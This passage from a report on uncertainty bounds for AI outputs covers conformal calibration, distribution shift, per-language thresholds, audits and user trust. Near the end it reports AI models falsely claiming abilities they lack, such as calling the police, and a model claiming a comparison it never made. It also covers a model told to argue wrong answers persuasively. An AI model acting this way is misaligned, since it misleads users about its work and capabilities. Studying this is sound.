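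Weak confidence scores partly explain why there were so few successes. On the three name-finding tasks, the two scores based on token probabilities were hardly better than chance at telling better answers from worse ones. The minimum share of questions a model must decline doesn't explain the result by itself, because a model that must decline at least 28 percent might still answer up to 72 percent.

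Kotte's procedure also made certification harder. It starts with the strictest threshold that passes at least 20 calibration answers and stops at the first failure. With 10 percent errors allowed, the betting test can't certify a threshold that passes fewer than about 49 answers, even if all are correct, and the Hoeffding bound requires 150. If the strictest threshold passes only 30 answers, the procedure stops there, even where a looser threshold would have qualified. So a usable threshold may exist in more than 11 percent of the combinations.

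### When the questions change

A wrapper's guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the ones it was calibrated on. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset, such as TriviaQA, and used them on another, such as Natural Questions. The error rate of the answers exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

These tests were severe, with model error rates on the new datasets ranging from 40 to 84 percent. To meet the target, any method would have had to decline at least 33 percent of the questions at the lowest error rate and 82 percent at the highest. The runs that met the target declined nearly every question. In a milder test, Kotte split datasets in their original order, which for the news articles meant by publication date. Fixed thresholds still missed the target in 15 of 25 cases.

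Even two parts of one published dataset can differ too much for a bound calibrated on one to hold on the other. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) calibrated a tweet classifier on a dataset's official development set and tested it on the official test set. The target was 90 percent coverage, but coverage for Moroccan Arabic was 79.8 percent, even though that language had its own threshold. When they shuffled the two sets together before dividing them, coverage returned to 90 percent.

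A change in the mix of jobs is easier to deal with than a change in prices. If a service calibrates separately for kitchens and old houses and has 90 percent coverage for each, a change in the proportion of each can't pull the average below 90 percent. But separate calibration doesn't help if timber prices double, because past errors then no longer show how large new ones will be.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with unforeseen changes by adjusting the ranges as true values arrive. The method keeps a working miss rate, which determines how wide the next range is, and updates it after every outcome:

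new working rate = old working rate + γ × (alpha − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. With alpha at 10 percent, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

In a test on stock market volatility that used only past prices, the ranges with a fixed working rate failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90 percent, varying about as much as it would by chance alone.

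The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If misses keep coming, the working rate eventually drops below zero, and the method then returns an infinite range, which can't miss. Gibbs and Candès use this to prove that after T outcomes, the observed miss rate differs from alpha by at most

(max(starting rate, 1 − starting rate) + γ) / (T × γ)

With a starting rate of 10 percent and the paper's step size, this limit is 181/T, where T is the number of outcomes. After 1,000 outcomes the miss rate could still be 18 points too high, and the limit falls to 1.8 points only after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 would give a limit of 1.9 points after 1,000 outcomes, but each miss would then move the requested level by 4.5 points, and the widths would swing sharply.

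This guarantee covers only the average over a long series, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one. A service could give ranges that miss most of the bills in the spring, give enormous ranges all summer and still have the right average by the end of the year. The method also needs the final bill for every range it gives. Renovation bills arrive months after the estimates, so if prices jumped, many more customers would get ranges that are too narrow before the method could adjust.

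Feedback is harder to get when the model can decline, because people usually check only the answers it gives. A model that declines everything gets no evidence that it could safely answer again. Kotte proves that when conditions can change arbitrarily, no method with only this feedback can guarantee the accuracy target at all times unless it never answers. A monitor that also learned the correct answers to declined questions met the target in all 16 transfers. On easier data, it answered 65 to 97 percent of the questions.

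Kotte also tried an adaptive threshold on the same transfers, and it failed in 14 of 16 at every step size. But the rule printed in Kotte's paper lowers the confidence threshold after a wrong answer, which lets more answers through. It should raise the threshold instead. If the program used the same rule, these failures are weak evidence about adaptive methods.

Without feedback, a method can at least look for signs that a case is unlike the data it was fitted to. In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) had language models propose equations to fit scientific data, such as the growth of a population, and then applied the equations beyond the range of the data. They used split conformal prediction to give each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Within the range of the data, coverage was about 90 percent. Beyond it, average coverage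 was 63 to 67 percent for their own system, depending on the version, and 37 percent for an older method that doesn't use a language model.

Several equations can fit the same data almost equally well and then diverge outside it. Cham and colleagues kept up to 24 equations for each problem and made the ranges wider where the equations disagreed. The ranges reached at least 88 percent coverage beyond the data on 83–92 percent of the 109 problems, up from 53–58 percent. On problems where the ordinary ranges had also reached 88 percent, the new ranges were not significantly wider. The method has no guarantee outside the data, and it can't help when all the equations make the same mistake.

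### One threshold in 51 languages

A single threshold can be much less reliable for some languages than for others. Vangala and Navya show this for a classifier that sorts news articles in 16 African languages by topic. The wrapper returns a set of possible topics for each article. If the set contains only one topic, the article is labeled automatically; otherwise it goes to a person. The target for coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct topic, was 90 percent. With one threshold for all languages, average coverage was 90.2 percent, but coverage for Somali was 77.5 percent. Only 79.5 percent of the automatic Somali labels were correct.

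With a separate threshold for each language, coverage was between 89.1 and 91.0 percent in every language, and 94.4 percent of the automatic Somali labels were correct. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough. But the share of Somali articles sent to a person rose from 9.5 to 42.9 percent, compared with under 8 percent for Nigerian Pidgin.

By the counting argument, some of this inequality is unavoidable. Suppose a model answering everything is wrong on 12 percent of questions in one language and 40 percent in another. If at most 10 percent of the answers it gives in each language may be wrong, it must decline at least 2 percent of the questions in the first language and 33 percent in the second. It could equalise the answer rates only by withholding correct answers from speakers of the first. Methods that return sets of answers face a similar conflict.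 *Beyond Procedure* (2026) notes that equal coverage can make the sets for some groups larger and therefore less useful.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a gap that differences in accuracy don't fully explain. They tested services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. Given 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, the services had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options. A program accepted the top option if its probability was at least 90 percent and otherwise passed the request to a person.

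When someone asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 98, 52 and 30 percent respectively. The program accepted only the English answer. Overall, the program accepted 59 percent of gpt-6-luna's answers in English, 36 percent in Swahili and 27 percent in Javanese. Even when a service answered correctly in both English and another language, the program accepted the English answer more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the service.

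In every language, at most 8.2 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. Someone who checked only the errors would think the threshold worked well, even though Javanese speakers had to wait for a person far more often. That gap remained when Yao and colleagues adjusted the figures so that every language had the same accuracy.

Giving each language its own threshold did not close the gap between English and other languages. With thresholds chosen for a 5 percent error rate, the share of requests the services answered was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for other languages. Certifying these thresholds also took many labels. With 300 labels per language, a standard test certified the thresholds in 63 percent of trials for Microsoft's service and 55 percent for Perplexity's, but only 11 percent for gpt-6-luna.

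Translating the requests into English first worked much better. At the 90 percent threshold, the gap on requests the services got right in both languages shrank to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but at the 5 percent error target, English still led by 7 to 14 points. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the services handled other languages, and a developer can reduce it while still meeting the error target.

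### When an average is enough

An average guarantee is enough for some users. A property company that renovates 500 houses a year, with a 90 percent range for each bill, can expect about 50 bills to fall outside their ranges. It pays every bill from the same budget, so it needn't care much whether the misses are mostly kitchens or old houses. An average guarantee is also enough for an archive that labels millions of articles to count how often topics occur, provided that errors in different directions roughly cancel out.

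Even the property company needs to know the size of the misses. A miss on a mansion and a miss on a kitchen count equally toward coverage, so if most of the misses are mansions, the company could run out of money even with exactly 90 percent coverage. It also has to take on the same mix of jobs as in the calibration set. If it uses the ranges to pick the jobs that look cheapest, the average over all jobs no longer applies to the ones it picks.

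Gibbs and colleagues give a similar example from drug research. Ranges for how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target can have the right average coverage and still be too narrow for the most promising candidates. A laboratory will spend money on those candidates, so correct ranges for the thousands it discards help little.

An average is also a poor guarantee when each person bears the consequences of their own miss. The homeowner has only one bill, and good ranges for other people's kitchens won't help her pay it. The most she can reasonably ask for is 90 percent coverage among old houses like hers, based on enough recent jobs to make the figure meaningful.

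## How can an outsider check that stated bounds are kept?

A service that sells renovation estimates might tell the homeowner that its 90 percent ranges contain the bill for 90 percent of old houses. She can't check this from one bill, and the service has an interest in the answer. A consumer organisation could check it without access to the model or any wrapper around it, because coverage depends only on the ranges the service gave and the bills that followed.

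### From the prompt to the verdict

The organisation should write its plan before it sees any ranges. The plan gives the model version, the exact prompt, the requested level, the number of questions and the rule for passing.

An outsider checking a model's error bounds also needs to define the true value. If the model estimates the cost of a renovation, the final bill may include work the homeowner added later, such as a second bathroom. Bank regulators have a similar problem, because traders go on buying and selling after the bank has forecast its risk for the day. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a standard from an international body of bank supervisors, requires banks to compare each forecast with both the actual profit or loss and what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's holdings. Misses are counted separately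 for each comparison, and the larger count is the official one. An auditor of renovation estimates could likewise record both the full bill and the bill for the work originally described.

The best questions are a random sample of real requests from people who agree to share their bills and whose building work has not started. Questions that the auditor's staff invent would probably be tidier than real ones. If the organisation wants a separate figure for old houses, it has to include enough of them in the sample.

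The auditor then asks each question once, from ordinary customer accounts so that the service can't give it special treatment. It records every reply with its date, including refusals and replies without a usable range. Leaving these out could make the model look better than it is, since Hobor and colleagues found that the questions Gemini 3 Pro skipped seemed to be harder. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts a day with a missing figure as a miss. An auditor can likewise count a reply without a usable range as a miss if the prompt did not allow the model to decline.

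Then the organisation waits for the bills. Someone who hasn't seen the ranges should decide what each final bill was, because a person who has seen them may be tempted to leave out an extra that pushes a bill just past the top of its range. The organisation then counts the misses, applies its rule, and publishes the ranges' widths and interval scores together with the coverage.

### How many ranges it takes

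If a service's true coverage is 90 percent, 100 ranges will produce ten misses on average, and the observed coverage has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Suppose the organisation fails any service with 17 or more misses. A service with 90 percent coverage then has about a 2 percent chance of failing. But a service with 85 percent coverage, which misses at one and a half times the stated rate, fails only about a third of the time.

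To be more certain of catching it, the organisation needs more ranges. The usual approximation is

n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

where p₀ is the promised coverage and p₁ is the lower coverage the auditor wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5 percent chance of rejecting a service whose coverage is exactly as promised, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the shortfall.

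| Promised coverage | Actual coverage | Ranges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 99% | 98% | about 980 |
| 99% | 98.5% | about 3,500 |

Checking a 99 percent claim takes about 11 times as many ranges as checking a 90 percent claim, mainly because misses are ten times rarer at the higher level. The ratio is about the same whether the service misses twice as often as promised or one and a half times as often.

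Large shortfalls are much easier to detect. In the test by Qin and Andriushchenko, the best model missed 209 of 1,000 outcomes instead of 100, which is more than 11 standard errors too many if the questions are independent.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that the service keeps its promise. If 90 of 100 ranges contain the bill, the true coverage could easily be 84 percent. The report should therefore include a confidence interval for the coverage. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compares several ways to calculate one. The textbook method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. The Wilson interval behaves roughly as if the auditor had added two hits and two misses to the data. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the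 true rate in at least 95 percent of samples, but is usually wider than it has to be. These are the 95 percent intervals for two possible results:

| Method | 90 of 100 ranges contain the truth | All 100 contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 84.1–95.9% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 82.6–94.5% | 96.3–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 82.4–95.1% | 96.4–100% |

The Wald interval is wrong in the second case, because 100 hits in a row can't show that the service never misses. The Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals differ little here, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for a certificate that people will rely on, and Wilson is good enough for comparing services.

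An auditor can also require the service to prove its claim. As with the document labels, the service needs at least 29 hits without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that its hit rate is above 90 percent, and at least 299 to show with the same confidence that it is above 99 percent.

### Tolerances and accuracy targets

An auditor can use the same arithmetic to check a bound such as "within 5 percent, nine times out of ten", because each estimate is either inside the tolerance or outside it. The auditor needs 316 estimates to distinguish an 85 percent success rate from the promised 90 percent. The plan has to specify what the 5 percent is a percentage of. If the estimate is 100,000 dollars and the bill is 105,200, the error is 4.9 percent of the bill but 5.2 percent of the estimate.

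If a service promises to be within 5 percent without saying how often, an auditor can only report how often its estimates were. One miss refutes a promise of "always", but 100 estimates without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 3 percent.

For an accuracy target, only the answers the model gives count towards the 316. If it answers 40 percent of questions, the auditor has to ask about 790. The auditor should report the answer rate with the result. The auditor could also ask the same questions with targets of 50 and 90 percent. If the model declines equally often at both targets, it is probably ignoring the target, as Wu and colleagues' model did.

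A one-sided test is enough, because accuracy above the target is not a breach. With a 5 percent chance of error, it needs about 250 answers to distinguish 85 percent accuracy from 90. A two-sided test would need more, because it splits that 5 percent between accuracy that is too low and accuracy that is too high.

### What bank regulators do

Bank regulators have run audits like this since the 1990s. A bank with a large trading business forecasts its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. This is a one-sided 99 percent range. Regulators compare the forecast with the bank's daily results, a practice called backtesting.

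Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test for the number of misses. If there are x misses in n forecasts, the test computes

2 × [(n − x) × ln((1 − x/n) / (1 − alpha)) + x × ln((x/n) / alpha)]

The result is zero when the observed miss rate equals the promised rate. If the true miss rate is as promised, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so a result above 3.84 counts as a failure. For 100 ranges at the 90 percent level, 16 misses give 3.4 and pass, but 17 give 4.6 and fail. Four misses also fail, with 5.1, because the test detects ranges that are too wide as well.

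The test often fails to detect bad forecasts at the 99 percent level. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's figures for a bank that exceeds its limit on 3 percent of days instead of 1 percent. The chance of catching it is 65 percent with a year of daily results and a cut-off of eight misses, and about 90 percent with two years of results.

Kupiec's test also ignores the order of the misses. Suppose a service gives 200 ranges at the 90 percent level and has 20 misses, eight of them directly after another miss. Kupiec's test gives zero because 20 is exactly the promised number of misses. But the miss rate is 40 percent after a miss (8 in 20) and about 7 percent after a hit (12 in 179). Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares these two rates and gives 14.9, far above the same limit of 3.84. Clusters like this suggest that the forecaster reacts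 too slowly when conditions change, as a renovation service might if it kept using old timber prices.

Christoffersen's test checks only for consecutive misses, so it can fail to detect misses that recur a week later. It can also fail to detect consecutive misses. Campbell simulated a bank whose 5 percent limit failed 20 percent of the time after a miss and 4.2 percent of the time otherwise. With one year of daily results, the test detected this pattern in 56 percent of cases.

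The Basel Committee uses a simpler rule, based on the number of misses in 250 trading days. The table, based on figures in the committee's guidance, shows how likely each outcome is for banks with different true coverage.

| Zone | Misses | True coverage 99% | True coverage 98% | True coverage 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
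| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

With a single cut-off, regulators would either punish many banks with accurate models or pass many with inaccurate ones. The Committee therefore added the amber zone, where a supervisor asks for more information before acting. A bank's capital requirement depends partly on a multiplier, which is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 through the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also bar the bank from using its model.

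An auditor of AI models could copy these zones. For 250 ranges at the 90 percent level, the Committee's method would start the amber zone at 33 misses and the red zone at 44. A model with 85 percent coverage would average 37 or 38 misses, and one with 79 percent coverage would average about 52. Banks must also document and explain every miss. For renovation estimates, such explanations would help separate misses caused by an old price list, which the service can correct, from those caused by rotten beams it can't see behind a wall.

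Other parts of the system depend on conditions that most AI services don't share. A bank can check its limit against the actual result every trading day, but an estimate for a renovation can't be checked until the work finishes months later. A bank that sets its limit too high usually has to hold more capital, so regulators can ignore it when a bank has too few misses. An AI service loses nothing by giving very wide ranges unless someone publishes their width. A consumer organisation also can't penalise an AI service or demand its records.

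Counting misses also ignores their size. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) suggests adding to the count the square of the amount by which each loss exceeds the limit. He simulated a common method that sets its limit using the past 500 days. The score that included size ranked this method below a perfect forecaster in 51.5 percent of simulations, compared with 38.0 percent for a plain count. For ranges, the interval score can account for the size of misses.

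An auditor can also learn more from each outcome by asking for ranges at several levels. Suppose a model gives 50, 80 and 95 percent ranges for each of 100 houses, each range inside the next. About 50 bills should fall inside the first range, 30 more inside the second and 15 more inside the third, with 5 outside them all. Pearson's test squares the difference between each actual and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. In Campbell's simulations, a test of this kind detected the crudest risk model 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for Kupiec's test at the 1 percent level. The gain is modest, but the extra ranges take almost no effort to produce.

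### Checking after every bill

The bills arrive one at a time, and the organisation will want to look at the results before all the bills have arrived. As with sampling, checking the results repeatedly would make an ordinary test unreliable.

A betting score avoids this. It works like the betting test for document labels, except that it grows when the model misses. Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, update it after every outcome:

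new score = old score × (1 + λ × (miss − alpha))

Here "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The auditor chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the outcome. For a 90 percent range with λ = 10/9, a miss doubles the score and a hit multiplies it by 8/9. If the model misses exactly 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score again has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

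Suppose the score starts at 1 and the first bill falls inside its range, which lowers the score to 0.89. The second bill is a miss, which doubles the score to 1.78. The next three bills are a hit, a miss and a hit, which bring it to 2.81. Three more misses raise it to 5.62, 11.24 and 22.47, so the organisation can raise the alarm after eight bills. In a series with fewer misses, hits can bring the score back down, with about six hits cancelling one miss.

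If the true miss rate is 20 percent, the alarm sounds after about 70 bills on average. If it is 15 percent, the same bets need about 800 bills, because they are too large for such a small shortfall. Setting λ to 5/9 makes the bets smaller, so that a miss multiplies the score by 1.5 and a hit by 0.944, and reduces that average to about 250. The auditor doesn't know the shortfall in advance, so practical versions adjust λ based on the results so far.

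The auditor can also bet differently on different cases, for example by betting only on old houses. Antonov and colleagues tried this on Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, with sales data from 1,115 Rossmann stores. They tested single percentiles, such as the sales figure that a store should stay below 70 percent of the time. For percentiles near the middle, auditors who saw only past hits and misses rarely raised the alarm. Auditors who also knew whether a promotion was running or the day was a Saturday raised it far more often. In simulations with correct forecasts, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent.

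*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the auditor choose groups during the audit. For example, after a few misses on brick houses, the auditor could draw more of them and bet on those. If the score reaches 20, the auditor has good evidence that coverage is too low in at least one group above a minimum size. In the paper's tests, this sometimes took as few as 20 observations. An audit that finds nothing is less informative, because a better auditor might have looked elsewhere. No audit can certify coverage for every individual house.

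### What defeats an audit

A model's training data may already contain the outcomes an auditor asks about. The simplest protection is to ask about outcomes that nobody knows yet and to store the model's ranges before the outcomes become public. If the auditor has to use past cases, they should date from after the model's training, and the auditor should block web searches that could reveal the results. The auditor can also ask the model for each outcome directly and leave out any case whose outcome seems to have been in the training data.

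An auditor can catch a service that mixes enormous ranges with zero-width ones by comparing it with a simple method chosen in advance. That method could, for example, set the ends of each range by multiplying the estimate by the same two factors every time, taken from last year's bills. The service passes only if it also has a better interval score than the simple method. A low limit on the number of infinite or zero-width ranges would help too.

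Related questions can make a small audit look large. Suppose the auditor asks for ten costs in each of 30 houses, such as the roof, the wiring and the kitchen. One dishonest builder could cause ten misses at once. If misses in the same house have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 ranges give as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent ones. The standard error is then 3.3 points instead of 1.7. Anglin recommends this kind of adjustment when several texts come from the same person. For the same reason, *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) kept all the forecasts for a storm together when dividing its data. With a betting score, the auditor can place one bet per house and score it by the share of that house's ten ranges that missed.

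Average coverage can be good even when coverage in some groups is poor. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) found average coverage close to the requested level, but one model's 95 percent ranges contained fewer than 80 percent of the outcomes in 6 percent of populations. The auditor should choose the groups that matter beforehand and collect enough cases in each. Testing five groups at the 5 percent level gives up to a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the groups are independent, so the auditor should test each group at the 1 percent level instead.

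The check should also group cases by facts known when the model gives its range. In the cyclone study, the 90 percent ranges for wind speed covered 91.7 percent of cases overall, but every method the researchers tested fell short on storms that strengthened rapidly. The shortfall is a useful warning, but part of it comes from grouping the storms by what they did after the forecast. Even a forecaster whose 90 percent ranges were right exactly 90 percent of the time overall would miss more often on a group like "houses that went far over budget".

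Developers update their models, sometimes without telling users, and an old result may not apply to the new version. The auditor can ask for a fixed version and put a date on the certificate. It can also repeat a few standard questions every week. If the ranges suddenly change, the auditor knows, before any bills arrive, that it may need a new audit.

A long run of good results can push a betting score close to zero, so it reacts slowly if an update makes the AI worse. One solution is to divide the starting stake into ten parts and begin betting with a new part after each update. The auditor raises the alarm when the parts together reach 20 times the starting stake. If only one version is bad, its part has to grow about 200-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes nearly twice as many bills.

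Some outcomes never become known because owners abandon renovations or stop answering letters. If 80 of 100 bills arrive and 74 are inside their ranges, coverage over all 100 could be anywhere from 74 to 94 percent, and the auditor should report both figures. Paying owners a little to send in their bills would probably narrow this gap more cheaply than adding new houses.

Late outcomes cause a similar problem. Jobs that go badly often take longer, so the first bills may come mostly from jobs that went well. Forecasts also tend to get worse over longer periods. *TinyCast* (2026) presents a forecasting model whose 80 percent ranges contained 83.0 percent of outcomes over short periods but only 60.0 percent over long ones. An auditor who used only questions with quick answers would have passed it. The plan should set the date for each result late enough for slow jobs to finish, and the sample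 should contain the same share of long jobs as the service normally handles.

For other questions, people could find the right answer, but checking every one would cost too much. A lawyer might need an hour to check a long legal summary. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses three cheap AI judges on such items and sends some of them to people. It can send doubtful items more often, but every item has some chance of a human check, normally at least 5 percent. Without that minimum, nobody would discover an error that all three judges make with confidence.

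## What happens when a bound is missed and nobody notices?

Few users have an auditor or keep their own record of ranges and outcomes. If a model's 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 75 percent of the time, the homeowner and thousands of other customers could keep relying on them for years. The best-documented precedent comes from banking. For language models, most of the evidence comes from experiments, and harm to users is plausible but mostly undocumented.

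### Why a miss stays hidden

A range that is too narrow looks better than an honest one. Yaniv and Foster point out in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) that a forecaster gets credit for precision immediately, but for accuracy only once the outcome is known.

The user may also learn very little from the outcome. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Financial or career advice can take years to prove right or wrong. The result of a job application depends on much besides the advice, and some questions about history or personal quarrels are never settled. People also tend to ask models about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to spot.

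A customer can conclude little from even a clear miss, because a well-calibrated 90 percent range also misses one time in ten. The service could count the misses across all its customers, but each customer sees only her own.

### Ten ranges at once

Suppose a renovation plan depends on ten cost estimates, for the roof, the wiring, the kitchen and so on, each with a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true cost. If the ranges miss independently, all ten will contain the true costs only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so at least one will miss in about two plans out of three.

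If the real coverage is 75 percent, the homeowner will get two or three misses in ten on average, rather than the one they expect. The chance that all ten bounds hold is only about 6 percent (0.75¹⁰). Several of the models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested had about 75 percent coverage.

She could ask for ten 99 percent ranges instead. If each range misses at most 1 percent of the time, the chances of a miss add up to at most 10 percent, so all ten ranges hold at least 90 percent of the time, whether or not the misses are related. But this works only if asking for more certainty raises coverage, and in FermiEval it did not.

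Misses are often related. If timber prices double, the roof, the floors and the kitchen may all go over their ranges at once. In the extreme case, where one cause decides every miss, all ten ranges hold 75 percent of the time and all ten miss the other 25 percent. The homeowner then gets a bad plan less often, but it is much worse when it happens.

When costs are added up, independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error in a sum of ten similar costs is only about 3.2 times the typical error in one of them. Errors with a shared cause don't cancel, so the total can be off by ten times the error in a single cost.

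### The cost of a wrong upper limit

Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks a model how many doses of a drug it will need each week. The model's 90 percent range is 80 to 120, so the pharmacy stocks 120 doses and expects to run short in 5 percent of weeks. Each unused dose expires, which wastes 5 dollars. Each dose the pharmacy is short requires an emergency delivery, which costs an extra 95 dollars.

If the risk of running short is 5 percent, 120 doses is the right amount to stock. On average, one more dose would save 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 dollars a week and waste 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 dollars. But if demand actually exceeds 120 in 15 percent of weeks, one more dose would save 14.25 dollars and waste only 4.25, so the pharmacy should stock more.

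The table shows the full cost if demand follows a normal curve centred on 100 doses:

| | Doses stocked | Weeks with a shortage | Missing doses per week | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the pharmacy expects | 120 | 5% | 0.25 | $125 |
| What actually happens | 120 | 15% | 1.5 | $250 |
| With a correct range | 132 | 5% | 0.4 | $199 |

The pharmacy pays twice what it planned. A correct range would save about 51 dollars a week, or about 2,650 dollars a year, but most of the extra cost would remain because demand varies more than the model implied. Shortages are three times as common as expected, and about six times as many doses are missing, because demand also exceeds the limit by more.

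A pharmacy sees its demand every week, so it should eventually notice a missed bound. But at the true shortage rate of 15 percent, it has a 54 percent chance of seeing at most one shortage in the first ten weeks, which would look normal.

### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Experiments give little reason to expect users to protect themselves by discounting ranges that look too precise. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results. Participants made their own forecast and then saw one from an adviser, usually a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75 percent chance of 30 to 60 points.

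In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always significant. The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good, which suggests that adding a range makes even poor advice more persuasive. The width of the range made no difference either, but only one study varied it, by comparing 75 and 95 percent ranges from a human adviser. The researchers built all the ranges from real data, so the studies don't show how people react to a range that is too narrow for its stated level.

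A narrow range might still change more minds. In *Advice Design to Increase the Use of Advice with an Interval*, Kagawa, Honda and Nosato (2024) asked 100 people in Japan to forecast passenger numbers on the New York subway, then showed them a range that supposedly came from an AI. On average, people moved 44 percent of the way from their own estimate to the middle of the range, but they tended to ignore the advice if their estimate was already inside the range. A narrower range leaves more estimates outside it, so it may influence more people, although the study did not test this directly.

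People also don't seem to notice when an AI's stated confidence is unreliable. In one experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 126 participants saw confidence scores that were either well or badly calibrated. Trust in the scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

Wording and length can change trust without helping people find errors. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three models, now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give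 50.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was long, at roughly 60 to 120 words, than when it was short. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation than with a bare statement of confidence.

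To see whether honest wording would help, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People judged the model's reliability better in those cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects well. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

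Showing more of a model's reasoning may not do much to help people catch its errors either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted wrong answers 54.2 percent of the time when they saw only the solution, 54.0 percent with the reasoning trace, and 51.0 percent with a summary of it. Each figure has a margin of plus or minus about 10 points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

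Feedback makes a much larger difference. Jones and colleagues had students discuss five science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which they instructed to argue for a given answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. They then measured how often it could change a student's mind on the fifth. In the first two experiments, the student had been unsure about the fifth question. In the third, the student had answered it correctly and confidently, and the model argued for the wrong answer.

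| Experiment | Students learned the right answers | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how often students followed its advice. Students in the second experiment rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both models' advice equally often. Trust started high and fell only when students saw the mistakes.

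These experiments are harsher than ordinary use because the model was trying to persuade people and the questions had only two possible answers. But the students with feedback learned the correct answers within minutes, while someone who asks for a renovation estimate may wait a year to find out the actual cost.

### Checks that never happened

A model whose ranges are too narrow has underestimated its own error. Telling the homeowner "I compared this estimate with 50 finished renovations" when it made no such comparison is a different failure. A wrapper can use past errors to widen the ranges, but that doesn't make the claim true. The false claim may also persuade her to skip a check she would otherwise have made. However, it can be caught before the bill arrives by checking a log of the model's searches and calculations for the comparison.

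In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) measured a related failure, in which models claim abilities they lack. Across 13,600 sessions, eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, played assistants in places such as a bar, a water park and a library. Their instructions gave them the role but did not specify what they could or couldn't do. In the bar scenario, someone had hit a customer with a bottle. When both sides argued in the chat, the models claimed or offered to do something they couldn't, such as calling the police, in 61 to 100 percent of sessions. When only the victim described the incident, four models never did this, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in 96 percent of sessions.

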